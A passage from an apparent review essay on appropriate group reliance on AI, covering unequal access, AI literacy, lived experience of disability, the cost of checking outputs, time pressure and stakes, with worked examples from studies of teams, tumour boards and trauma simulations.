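Many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text almost word for word from the AI, while a smaller but substantial share took none. These figures don't measure how appropriate their reliance was, because someone who checked every sentence and found it sound would have kept as much as someone who checked nothing. The study did not record which of the AI's suggestions were good or what participants would have written without them.

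### Who has access to the AI

Giving only some members access to the AI should have mixed effects on reliance. Members without access can form their own views, so their agreement or disagreement is more informative to the group. But they may see only what their colleagues choose to pass on, which makes the AI's answer harder to check.

Han and Ren (2025), in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, studied 120 students at a university in China, working face to face in pairs. Each pair wrote a press release about an electric bicycle without AI and then one about augmented-reality glasses. For the second task, the researchers randomly gave 40 pairs a single link to Kimi, a Chinese language model, for one member to use, and gave the other 20 pairs a link for each member. Marketing professionals rated the texts from 1 to 7.

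| | Quality | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| First task, nobody had AI | 4.98 | 30.5 |
| Second task, one member had AI | 5.65 | 10.0 |
| Second task, both members had AI | 5.25 | 15.2 |

The pairs with one link wrote better press releases than those with two and finished about five minutes sooner. That comparison is randomised, so it is fairly strong evidence for this task. The comparison with no AI is weaker because the same pairs had already practised on one press release and were now writing about a different product.

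Han and Ren's explanation is less secure. They argue that unequal access led to more disagreement, which increased cognitive diversity, which in turn improved quality. They measured cognitive diversity by using software to represent the meaning of everything each member said as a list of numbers, then calculating the distance between the two members' lists. But if one member reads out Kimi's text and the other comments on it, their words will differ even if they think alike. The members might also have disagreed more because the text was good enough to be worth arguing about. Han and Ren assigned access at random, but not disagreement or diversity, so they can't establish that one caused the other.

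They also found that one member came to ask a larger share of the questions. In the first task, the member who asked more questions asked about 1.3 times as many as the other, and with one link this ratio rose by about 1.8. Han and Ren think the member without AI asked and the member with it answered. This seems likely, but the ratio doesn't show which member asked more.

The experiment did not measure reliance. Pairs with one link may have finished in ten minutes because they coordinated well, or because one member pasted in Kimi's draft and the other accepted it. In practice, access is also rarely random. *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025) describes primary-school groups that decided for themselves who used the AI. Some left it to one fixed member, while others let everyone use it. Having a fixed member made the work more structured,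 but didn't necessarily increase participation by pupils who were already less involved.

### Status, AI literacy and familiarity

A member's rank should influence the group's decision only if higher-ranking members are more often right about the question. In practice, junior members may keep quiet when a senior colleague backs the AI. None of the experiments described so far varied rank, so they can't show how large this effect is. *The Cybernetic Teammate* comes closest, because the researchers randomly chose one member of each pair to share their screen and submit the solution. Whether this was the research or the commercial member made no significant difference to the results, but controlling the document gives someone much less status than being the other person's manager. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) addresses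 unequal power more directly, with a language model that supports dissenters by making counterarguments or mediating.

AI literacy means being able to understand, use and critically evaluate AI, and the best evidence on it comes from research on individuals. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Access to the model raised performance on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at getting useful output from the model, filtering it and verifying it predicted the gains, while academic grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the subject's main concepts reduced the differences between them.

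One AI-literate member might check the AI's output for the whole group, or might be the only person who sees a need to. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), based on interviews with 19 professionals, emphasises that people learn about generative AI from colleagues, who also influence how they use it. Good and bad habits could both spread this way. *When Student Groups Use Generative AI in Collaborative Activities*, a study of video recordings, suggests that members' skills and how well aligned they are can affect a group's use of AI, but it does not show whether that use was appropriate.

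Opinions about AI can also keep useful habits from spreading. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) examines a company where one participant divided their employees into those who used AI and "those who think it is very scary". A human resources leader described the team member in charge of AI agents as "a bit alone in this". Staff tried out different tools and ways of working, but few teams had agreed when and how to use AI. Without such an agreement, a group may adopt its most enthusiastic member's standard for checking AI output.

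Familiarity can mean group members' experience with the AI or with one another. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) followed students who completed individual assignments and then a team project. Their use of language models fell sharply when the teams formed and largely recovered as they settled in, but, worryingly, they did not resume their earlier habits of verifying the output. Each member may have assumed somebody else was checking. However, the team stage always came later in the course, and students who had kept working alone might also have checked less as the term went on. The first team assignment also involved no coding, which accounts for part of the initial drop in use.

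### Accuracy, detection and willingness to object

A change in membership can affect how often the group would be right without AI, how well it can tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, and how willing its members are to object. These effects are easy to confuse. The macroeconomics study didn't measure them separately, so a better solution could have come from any of the three. The tutors in Chen's study were less willing than lay people to follow GPT-4, but they were no more accurate on their own and no better at detecting its errors. The diverse groups in Chiang's study agreed with COMPAS less often, but this may only be because they were more willing to object.

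As with the confident objectors discussed earlier, more objections help only if members can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones well enough. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two groups overrule it whenever a member voices a doubt. Both groups doubt 60% of the AI's wrong answers, but the first doubts 10% of its right answers and the second doubts 40%. The first group would be right on 84% of the questions, and the second on 60%.

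| | Accuracy if members voice half their doubts | Accuracy if they voice all of them |
|---|---|---|
| First group (doubts 10% of right answers) | 82% | 84% |
| Second group (doubts 40% of right answers) | 70% | 60% |

Encouraging members to speak up helps the first group slightly but harms the second a lot. The second group would do best to follow the AI every time until its members get better at recognising errors.

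A group that judges accurately without AI won't necessarily catch the AI's errors either, since its members may make the same mistakes. If the charity's board recruited a second former teacher from the same district, its judgments of that district's schools without AI would probably improve. But she might not help the board catch more of the AI's errors if both teachers remember the same schools from the same years. She could still help in another way, because the first teacher might be more willing to object to the AI's recommendation if she expected the second to back her up.

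## Lived experience as a ground for trusting or discounting AI

Lived experience is knowledge a person has from having been in a situation, rather than from reading or being told about it. The former teacher on the charity's board, for example, may know which school in her old district actually uses its laboratory.

Lived experience is easy to confuse with expertise, identity and opinion. On a team designing a service for wheelchair users, an occupational therapist may know a great deal about wheelchairs without ever having depended on one. Somebody who started using a wheelchair last week belongs to the group the service is for, but has had little time to learn what getting around in one involves. A member who has used one for twenty years has that experience, but it doesn't make her opinion about the colour of the logo any more likely to be right. Identity is useful mainly when a group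 knows nothing else about a person. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* makes this point about social position, which can serve as a proxy for sources of knowledge that others can't observe. Once colleagues know what a member has been through, they should rely on that instead.

Lived experience can affect a group's reliance on AI by giving a member knowledge to check the AI's output and by changing how much that member trusts it. These effects can occur separately. A member may distrust the AI on a subject where she can't catch its mistakes, or trust it on one where she could.

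### An argument for relying less

The case for caution can be set out as an argument.

1. Some questions turn on knowledge that people gain by being in a situation.
2. A language model has only reports of that situation, and has many more from some people than from others.
3. A group in which nobody has been in the situation can't check the model's output about it.
4. Such a group should therefore rely on the AI less on these questions, even though they are the ones it is most tempted to ask.

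The best-developed support for the claim about experience comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know. According to *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003), its central idea is that people disadvantaged by a social order may know some things better than the people it favours. Wylie's main example is Blanche, the heroine of a mystery novel by Barbara Neely, who is a Black domestic worker for a rich white family. The family talks as if she weren't there, so she hears things that outsiders don't. She checks what she hears with other domestic workers, and she has become quick at reading her employers' motives because her living depends on it. She also has no stake in believing the family's account of itself.

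Wylie argues that this advantage is neither automatic nor general. People in the same social position don't all think alike, and being in it is not enough to understand it. She distinguishes a social location, which a person simply has, from a standpoint, which a person develops by thinking critically about how that location affects what they know. The advantage also covers only some questions. Factory workers on the Mexican border know in detail how managers get more work out of them, but may not know why the company moved the factory there or where it will go next. Similarly, a wheelchair user may know which doors in a building are too heavy to open, but not what the building regulations require or what a new door costs.

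Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, objects to a stronger view, that people in dominant positions can never learn anything important about oppression they don't experience. Some standpoint theorists claim that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint, and that everyone without it faces serious limits on what they can know. Tilton traces the stronger view to these two claims and rejects the first. She argues that outsiders start at a disadvantage but can overcome it with effort, and that telling them otherwise gives them an excuse for ignorance.

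If Tilton is right, the argument's opening claim holds only in a weaker form. On some questions, people who have been in a situation usually know more, and others need time and effort to catch up. This also weakens the case for dismissing AI on principle. If a colleague who walks can learn a good deal about wheelchair use from what wheelchair users tell her, then their reports contain much of that knowledge, and language models are trained on many such reports. How much a model learns from them is an empirical question.

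### What a language model gets from reports

Most of the relevant research tests AI stand-ins, which are models asked to answer as if they belonged to some group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives a reason why these models may express what outsiders think about a group. The models learn from internet text, which rarely identifies its author, and someone who can see may well have written a passage that mentions a blind person.

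They tested this with four models from 2023 and 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then compared the models' answers with both sets. When asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

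The impaired-vision category included colour-blind people, who can see crowds well, so part of the gap may come from a mismatch between the persona and the people who answered. But the pattern also appeared outside disability, and it was even stronger for white people (23 of 24). The researchers suggest that outsiders mention white people's race more often than white people do themselves. Having a lot of text about a group therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem if the text that names the group mostly comes from other people.

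Newer models have a related weakness. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to predict how Americans with particular combinations of traits had answered opinion surveys. The effects of two traits roughly add up among real respondents, but the models mostly behaved as if they had been told only one. For GPT-4o-mini, a single trait explained the errors better than the two together in 78.4% of cases. The researchers estimated that this figure would be about 40% for a model that combined both traits properly and about 84% for one that ignored one of them. It was 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, both on a smaller set of surveys. Telling a model to combine the traits, or to reason step by step, didn't help.

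The models were especially likely to drop race and religion, the traits that made the most difference to real opinions. *A Tale of Two Identities* instead found race too prominent in 1,512 personas that three models wrote, compared with what people wrote about themselves. The findings are compatible, because a model can fill a life story with racial markers and still fail to predict how race affects someone's answer to a survey question. A group that asked for a persona would see the markers and might mistake them for depth of understanding.

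These studies bear most directly on groups that ask an AI to play the absent user, and less on groups that ask it for facts or advice. Its answers to those requests cover some disabilities more than others. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models general accessibility questions and found that the answers often dealt with vision, hearing and mobility, but much less with speech, developmental conditions and mental health. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites earlier work that found more stereotypes and more factual errors in answers to questions that mentioned disability.

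Wheelchair users are therefore a relatively favourable case for AI, and some of them rate its advice highly. *Accessibility Scout* (Huang, Froehlich and colleagues, 2025) showed six daily wheelchair users photographs of places in which GPT-4o had marked possible obstacles. All six found these notes useful, particularly compared with the accessibility information they could find online. The notes were as good or better when the model also had the person's own description of how they move. The sample was small, and finding the notes useful doesn't show that they were correct. Still, if wheelchair users find a summary of reports about wheelchair use helpful, it would be odd to tell a team that such reports can't capture anything about it.

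The improvement from personal descriptions shows that members with lived experience can include it in their question to the AI, as well as use it to check the answer.

### What a group can check without having been there

A team with no wheelchair user can still check much of the AI's output. It can measure a doorway, look up the legal maximum for a slope, visit a station, or ring a disabled people's organisation. Such a team is unable to check the output only if its members stay in the meeting room and rely on what they already know. Many meetings are like this, including the charity's half-hour one, but a group can often change that.

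Borrowing a wheelchair for an afternoon would probably reveal a step that nobody had noticed, but it has a poor reputation as a way to learn what disability is like. *ToPSen* (2025) cites studies in which people who tried simulations like this came away thinking mostly about helplessness, and reports that advocates prefer "being with" disabled people to trying to "be like" them. Such a brief exercise also can't teach the skills and workarounds that people develop over years. AI simulations have the same weakness, and *NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool built to avoid it. The tool uses a language model to generate assumptions about how somebody might use an interface, which designers can inspect and change, and does not present them as a neurodivergent person's testimony.

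A bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because an unreliable AI can still be more accurate than the team using it. Suppose the AI correctly answers 70% of the questions that depend on experience of using a wheelchair, and a team of people who all walk correctly answers 55%. If the team relies less on the AI and more on its own guesses, its decisions will get worse. The argument shows that the team should be less confident in the AI's answer and that finding a better source is worth more effort than usual, but not that the team should prefer its own view.

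Using AI in place of people seems most tempting when those people are hard to reach. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study thought AI agents would be especially valuable early in a project, when a team has little access to the people concerned, though one added that involving a real person would be much better. The researchers warn against using an agent's input as "a substitute for lived experiences". Rennard and Xypolopoulos observe the same temptation in survey research. A single wave of a major American survey panel includes roughly thirty Black Republicans, while a model can generate a thousand simulated ones at almost no cost.

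### A team with and without a wheelchair user

Suppose a city's transport office wants to build a journey planner for wheelchair users. A team of five asks an AI to identify which of 200 routes are passable, based on street photographs.

Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, tested AI on a similar task at 407 places on the University of Florida campus. They compared the models' accessibility ratings, based on street photographs, with how long a wheelchair lingered at each place. The chair tended to spend longer where the best model's rating was low. The correlation was −0.40, so the ratings accounted for about 16% of the variation in lingering time. When the model also had accessibility standards and guidance from wheelchair users and professionals, the correlation strengthened to −0.54 and the share rose to about 29%. The models struggled with subtle surface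 damage, temporary obstacles and anything that depended on the camera's angle.

Even the benchmark in this experiment lacked lived experience, because it came from a researcher pushing a non-disabled person in the chair. Somebody who propels their own chair might slow down in different places. The researchers acknowledge that the chair may also have stopped for traffic lights, so a weak correlation doesn't always mean a wrong rating. Since the standards and the guidance were provided together, the experiment can't show how much the wheelchair users' part contributed.

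Now suppose that one of the five team members uses a wheelchair and knows the city. She reviews the AI's ratings and objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The team can accept all her objections, or visit the routes in question to check them. A team without her can make the same number of visits, but has to pick the routes at random. The table assumes that a visit always shows whether a rating is right.

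| Routes rated correctly, out of 200 | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 160 | 190 |
| No wheelchair user, random visits | 168 (40 visits) | 191 (25 visits) |
| Team accepts every objection | 168 | 177 |
| Team visits every disputed route | 184 (40 visits) | 196 (25 visits) |

The team gains by taking her word over the weaker AI's. Doing the same with the stronger AI would lose the team a net 13 correct ratings, because 19 of her 25 objections would be mistaken. But the other six would identify six of the AI's ten errors, whereas 25 random visits would be expected to find only one. Her experience therefore remains valuable even when the AI is right far more often than she is, provided the team uses it to decide where to look. This matters more as AI improves, because a team that asks only whether she or the AI is usually right would end up ignoring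 her.

Some of her apparently mistaken objections may be valid. A slope that stops her manual chair may be easy for a powered one, so the same route may be passable for some people and not for others. All six of Huang's participants assessed the same kinds of places differently, according to their needs. One said his requirements depended on whether a place would be his permanent home or a temporary stay. A planner that gives each route a single verdict ignores these differences. Neither the AI's ratings nor a count of its errors would reveal this fault, and a wheelchair user might well be the first on the team to point it out.

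The same differences limit what one member can contribute. If an obstacle troubles 30% of wheelchair users, there is a 30% chance that it troubles a team's only wheelchair user. The chance that it troubles at least one of three users picked at random is 66%, and for five it is 83%. A team with one wheelchair user should therefore still consult other wheelchair users, and shouldn't expect that member to speak for all of them.

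Making her the spokesperson would also be unfair to her. She would have to do extra work, perhaps describe her body to colleagues to justify an objection, and take the blame if other wheelchair users disliked the result. Tilton's criticism applies here because colleagues who say that only she can understand these questions excuse themselves from learning about them. Her colleagues could measure the doorways and read the standards themselves, and the office could pay several outside wheelchair users to test the disputed routes. She could then choose how much of her own experience to share.

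### How experience changes trust

Two participants in Johnson's mixed-reality workshops interpreted the agents' avatars in opposite ways. When an agent raised bias against people of colour during one discussion, one participant, a person of colour, imagined dismissing its contribution because it reminded them of other people who discuss the subject "without the lived experience of it". Another participant thought a visible mismatch between an avatar's background and the perspective it presented could be useful, as "a reminder there to not take them at face value".

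Both would give the agent's account of experience less weight, which seems right, since it has none. They differ over what to do with the rest of its contribution. Tests can establish whether a camera misidentifies people of colour more often than others, and a group that rejected this claim along with the account of experience might under-rely on the AI. The participant who welcomed the reminder leaves room to judge the two separately. But the reminder depends on the designer's choice of avatar, and it would disappear if the same agent had a matching face, even though the agent would still have no lived experience.

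In 2024, Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues held design sessions with 27 freelancers for *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026). One participant also compared AI with first-hand advice, preferring answers on Reddit to ChatGPT's because the people who wrote them "have faced these problems in real time" and had solved them. The researchers conclude that freelancers rely on their peers' lived experience, but they quote only this participant making the comparison. Nobody tested the participant's impression that Reddit's answers work more often. It has some logic, since a fix that worked for one person has been tested, unlike a suggestion that only sounds plausible. But people whose fix failed may be less likely to post it.

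Another participant used his lived experience to check the AI's teaching examples. He complained that they didn't fit the places where his learners lived, so he had to find his own. Yet he also said that he was over-relying on AI and consulted it on "every other task" before thinking about a solution himself. Noticing that the AI was weak on what he knew from experience had apparently not made him cautious elsewhere. He offered himself as an example of the problem, though his reliance may be reasonable if the AI is better at his technical work.

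Being at a disadvantage does not reliably make people more sceptical of AI. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews interviews and first-person accounts in which disabled people were early and heavy users of language models. Blind users described the models as "the king of knowledge", and autistic workers who wanted help with communication treated one as "the only thing I can trust". In other studies, disabled participants found the models' output reductive or condescending. People whose colleagues have often misunderstood them may have good reason to prefer a patient machine, while those who have met the same stereotypes all their lives may recognise them at once in its answers.

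The people who trust an AI most may be unable to check it. A blind person who asks for a description of a photograph knows best what the description is for, but can't compare it with the picture. In a group, a blind member and a sighted colleague could check the description together, with the colleague comparing it to the picture and the blind member saying what important information it left out.

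Few controlled experiments have tested this in groups. The studies of trust described here are mostly interviews and workshops, so they show which reactions people have but not how common they are or whether they improve decisions. The effect of past AI errors has been measured in individuals. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback made participants much harder for a consistently wrong model to persuade. A group member with lived experience may get such feedback on her own, because she can see that the AI has called an impassable pavement passable. Her colleagues can't see the error, so her trust may fall while theirs doesn't. If she doesn't tell them which errors she found, they may put her doubts down to a dislike of AI.

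## What the group is doing: task, stakes and time

How much a group should rely on an AI depends heavily on how easily it can check the output, because a group that can check an answer easily hardly needs to know how reliable the source is. A wheelchair user, for example, can often tell from memory that an AI is wrong about a pavement. Most groups have to do some work to find out whether an output is right, and sometimes they can't find out before they have to act, however much work they do.

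As a rough rule, a check is worth making when

chance the output is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

A group can gain more for its time by checking a low-risk AI output than a high-risk one. Suppose an AI has drafted the charity board's budget for a $50,000 grant, and there is a 5% chance that the budget contains an arithmetic mistake that would waste $4,000. One member with a spreadsheet would certainly find the mistake in ten minutes, so the check saves $200 on average. The AI also predicts that the chosen school will still be using the equipment in five years. There is a 30% chance that this is wrong, in which case the whole $50,000 is wasted. But the board has little evidence to go on, and an hour's discussion among all five members would have only a 1% chance of exposing such an error. The discussion therefore saves $150 on average and takes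 five hours of people's time.

The type of task largely determines what a check can find.

| Kind of task | Example | What the group can check before acting | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | a budget total, a program | the answer itself | nobody makes the check |
| Prediction | a diagnosis, a hiring decision | the facts behind it and the AI's past record | errors that nobody learns about |
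| Idea generation | ways to raise a café's sales | each idea, but not what is missing | fixation and sameness |
| Value judgement | whether need or readiness matters more | the facts and the weights | adopting priorities that nobody chose |

### Answers that can be checked on the spot

Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers quickly and reliably. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They accept its correct answers and sort the other images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%. If they couldn't check its answers, they would do best to ignore the AI.

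Many checks can only confirm an AI's answer or only refute it. A drawn path that leads out of a maze proves that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A program that crashes is faulty, but one that runs may still give wrong results. A small change to the question can also make a check useless. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a drawing of the path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a board that asks an AI for the cheapest supplier should ask for every supplier's price.

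Checking AI output also takes more of a group's time if everybody waits for it. Six minutes of checking in front of five people uses half an hour of their combined time, so it is usually better to have one member do it before the meeting. The group needs to name that member, or each person may assume that someone else has done it.

### Predictions whose truth comes later

A hiring panel can check whether an AI has a candidate's employment dates right, but when it decides, it can't check whether she will be good at the job. Later, it sees only how the people it hired perform. Suppose the AI recommends 20 of 100 applicants, the panel hires them, and 15 do well. The panel learns that 75% of the AI's recommendations were right, but not how the 80 people it turned away would have done. If the AI is bad at spotting unconventional talent, a panel that always follows its recommendations will never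 find out.

A single outcome is also weaker evidence about the AI than it seems, because a sensible prediction can turn out wrong, as with the two identical loan applicants described earlier. A group needs a record of many similar cases to judge the AI, rather than one striking failure.

An AI's explanation occasionally reveals an error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, doctors should be suspicious. But the diagnosis could still be right, so they should re-examine the case rather than adopt the opposite diagnosis.

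### Ideas, and what the list leaves out

When a group brainstorms with AI, a bad idea does little harm because anyone can cross it out. The greater risk is that the AI's suggestions fix the group's attention on a few themes, or that many groups end up with the same ideas. Both problems are hard to notice because members can't see the ideas they would otherwise have had, or the lists of other groups using the same AI.

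Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, studied 24 people at a Japanese university. In 15-minute sessions, participants thought of ways to attract more customers or visitors to a café, cinema, park or library. They worked by text chat, first in groups of three without AI, then twice in groups of three with it, and finally alone with it. The AI, based on GPT-4o mini, offered three ideas each time someone asked, and in the group sessions everyone could see the request and the reply.

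Groups without AI produced an average of 17.4 ideas of their own, and groups with it produced 8.1 in the next session. Two evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of the human ideas, although eight groups per condition are too few to rule out a difference. Participants also rated their own effort slightly lower with the AI (5.03 out of 7, compared with 5.67), but that difference could be due to chance. Kamada and colleagues suggest that members relied on the AI and left the work to it.

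The order of the sessions makes this hard to confirm. The researchers swapped the topics between groups, but every group worked without AI first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the fall. The number of ideas also varied. In the third session, when groups again used AI but on different topics, participants produced 4.3 ideas each, or about 13 per group.

The fall also does not show that the groups over-relied on the AI. Human ideas made up about 40% of the total in the second session, so those groups had roughly 20 ideas to choose from, at least as many as before. Whether they were worse off depends on how good the AI's ideas were, but the evaluators rated only the human ideas.

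The experiment also found no reliable sign of sameness among ideas. If anything, ideas from groups with AI were less alike than those from individuals with AI. They were also more original (3.94 out of 7, compared with 3.19), more detailed and more varied in perspective. This suggests that working with others may protect against the narrowing that Kamada and colleagues report from earlier research, in which individuals' AI-assisted stories were more alike. But participants always worked alone in the last session, so tiredness could also explain this result.

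### A design for a bicycle-parking app

Design work combines ideas, checkable details and predictions about what will work. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) observed 18 pairs of software professionals designing an app to help students find bicycle parking on a campus. Each pair had up to 90 minutes on a video call, a list of requirements and a chat tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo to use as they liked. The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024, and the model was far weaker than those of late 2026.

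Two pairs made no real use of the model. Five asked it for information, for example about Google Maps, but produced the design themselves. Eight had it generate parts of the design, usually as a first draft, and three had it produce the whole document. Design experience did not seem to explain these choices.

Most participants, including the novices, examined the output carefully. One pair noticed that a proposed interface had no field for a photograph. Another redrew a generated diagram and found mistakes in the original. A third kept only three of ten suggested requirements. These checks took fairly little effort, because the pairs could compare the output with the requirements or with their own plans.

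The pairs checked the details of the model's output, which were easy to check, but were less likely to ask whether a different design would be better. Only three pairs sought alternatives, and Jackson and colleagues think that starting from the model's draft anchored the design early. One pair asked the model to choose a software framework and adopted its choice, although the drawbacks of such a decision may not appear until long after the meeting. So a group that checks an output's details carefully isn't necessarily relying on it appropriately.

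Of the 16 pairs that used the model for the task, ten mainly shared one copy, with one partner typing, and six mainly used separate copies. One of these six asked both copies similar questions to compare the answers, which is an easy way to find alternatives. Another found that its two designs were diverging and switched to sharing one copy. The researchers did not assess the quality of the designs, so it isn't clear which approach worked better, or whether the pairs that relied on the model most should have relied on it less.

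### Value judgements

Suppose the AI scores two of the charity's candidate schools out of ten for need and for readiness to use the grant. The first school gets 9 and 4, and the second gets 6 and 8. If need and readiness count equally, the second school wins 7 to 6.5. If need counts for 60%, the first wins 7 to 6.8. The first school comes out ahead once need counts for more than about 57%.

The board can check the scores, but facts can't settle whether the weight should be 50% or 60%. If the board accepts the AI's recommendation without noticing the weights, the decision reflects a priority that no member chose. The board has then relied on the AI inappropriately, even if the second school does very well with the money. If the members see the weights, discuss them and agree with them, the decision is theirs even though the AI proposed it.

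The board would still have to defend the charity's priorities to donors and to the schools that lost out, and an AI doesn't gain the authority to set those priorities just because it might weigh the considerations more consistently than a tired committee. It would be better to ask the AI which interests the board has overlooked, and how much the weights would have to change to alter the result. The members also need to talk to one another. If they respond less to each other when an AI joins in, as students discussing a mountain-rescue dilemma did, the decision may reflect less of what they think.

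### Time pressure

Lack of time makes checking AI output harder, but it also makes people's own judgement worse, so some extra reliance on AI can be appropriate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked individually, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI was an image-recognition system rather than a generative model. For half of the images, participants had only ten seconds.

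The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. This increase looks reasonable, because the AI helped at least as much under time pressure. The time limit raised the average error of unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, and that of estimates made with the AI from 11.7 to 12.2. The difference in benefit was not statistically significant.

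Participants also changed some right answers to wrong ones after seeing a wrong estimate. An answer counted as right if it put the percentage on the correct side of a 25% clinical threshold. These changes occurred in 19 of 280 decisions (7%) with the time limit and in the same number without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But each condition had only 19 such mistakes, and the errors varied widely in size, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI, because people's estimates of the same image vary from one occasion to the next. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automated advice, while others found that it reduced it.

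For longer tasks, the value of early access to an AI seems to depend on the deadline. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. Working alone, they read seven documents about polluted water and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer to help clean it up in return for dropping lawsuits. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o throughout, only in the first third, only in the last third, or not at all. The scores mostly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

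With ten minutes, people who had the AI only at the start scored 3.80 and those who had it throughout scored 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who began without it tended to do better. The extra time helped them a lot but did little for those who had the AI from the start. People who got the AI late wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it.

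A group can't apply these times directly, because its members have to share the time to speak. Five people in a 30-minute meeting have an average of six minutes each, so half an hour may be ample for one reader but too short for a board. If the same pattern holds for groups, members would do well to read and think alone before the meeting when they can, and to start with the AI when they can't. However, participants in this experiment worked alone, and a higher essay score doesn't show that they accepted only good advice.

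### Stakes, and who answers for the decision

High stakes justify more checking of an AI's answers. Relying less on the AI, which people often think high stakes call for, increases errors if the alternative is less accurate. When an AI is right 90% of the time and a group 80%, ignoring the AI doubles the number of errors, and higher stakes make each error more serious. High stakes don't guarantee that checking will work, though. Paying individuals for accuracy only partly protected them from an AI's wrong answers.

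Stakes also matter when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a dangerous condition is 50 times as bad as ordering an unneeded test, doctors should order the test whenever the chance of the condition is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. They should therefore act on an AI's warning even if such warnings are usually wrong, but be much more cautious about accepting its reassurance.

Institutions often decide in advance how much influence an AI may have. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models in a German hospital's tumour board, a meeting of 8 to 12 specialists who recommend treatment for cancer patients. The ethics committee required the board to decide each of the 17 cases before seeing the models' recommendations. The board could then change its decision only if a model's output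 included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

In one case, the board added an examination after a model's output flagged an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up. The specialists could easily verify this in the patient's record. The models' treatment advice was much harder to verify, and often worse. Members judged that it contained potentially dangerous information in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Even cautious advice could cause harm. The second model suggested a PET-CT scan for 13 of the 17 patients, and acting on every such suggestion would have exposed patients to radiation and delayed their treatment.

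The committee's rule protected the board from over-relying on the models, but it may have encouraged under-reliance. Members said the models' advice could improve the decision in 30% and 23% of ratings, yet only one decision changed. These figures don't prove under-reliance, because several members rated each case and a possible improvement may be minor. Buhr and colleagues also had no record of which treatments turned out best, and they chose models that could run on an ordinary laptop to keep patient data inside the hospital. With a much stronger model, the same rule could harm patients more than it protects them.

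Accountability can also lead people to put their independence ahead of accuracy. For example, workers relied less on a good AI because an evaluator could see their reliance. It is fairer to judge people on whether they had good reason to follow or overrule the AI at the time. If a hospital punishes only the doctors who followed incorrect AI advice, its staff will learn to ignore the AI even when it is right.

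### Emergency teams in training

The tumour board had time to deliberate. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) put teams under more pressure in a simulation at a Finnish hospital. They randomly assigned eight teams, of 41 final-year students in total, to work with or without GPT-4o mini. Each team handled 18 short scenarios using mannequins and models. Some scenarios required practical procedures and others required quick answers to medical questions. The students had no training in using the AI and all wrote to it in Finnish.

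The four teams without AI were right in 67 of 72 cases (93%), and the four with AI were right in 60 (83%). All four AI teams were right in the same 15 scenarios and wrong in the same three, which concerned a procedure for repairing a broken shin bone, its complications, and when to open a patient's chest. The AI teams did better in one scenario, on the anatomy of the lower leg, where only two of the four teams without AI were right.

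The identical errors are consistent with the teams having copied the same wrong answers. Facilitators saw them defer to the AI with little discussion or verification, and turn to the laptop instead of talking. But the researchers didn't record the AI's answers or what the students thought beforehand, so the errors may have had another cause. With four teams on each side, the overall difference in accuracy could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

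The facilitators rated teamwork at 5 out of 5 for every team without AI, and at 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the teams with it. They knew which teams had the AI, which may have influenced the ratings. Still, the observations suggest that when a team stops talking in order to read, it loses one of its easiest checks, a colleague saying that something sounds wrong. The AI didn't consistently slow the teams down, so response time alone would not have revealed this loss.

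### Groups that are there to learn

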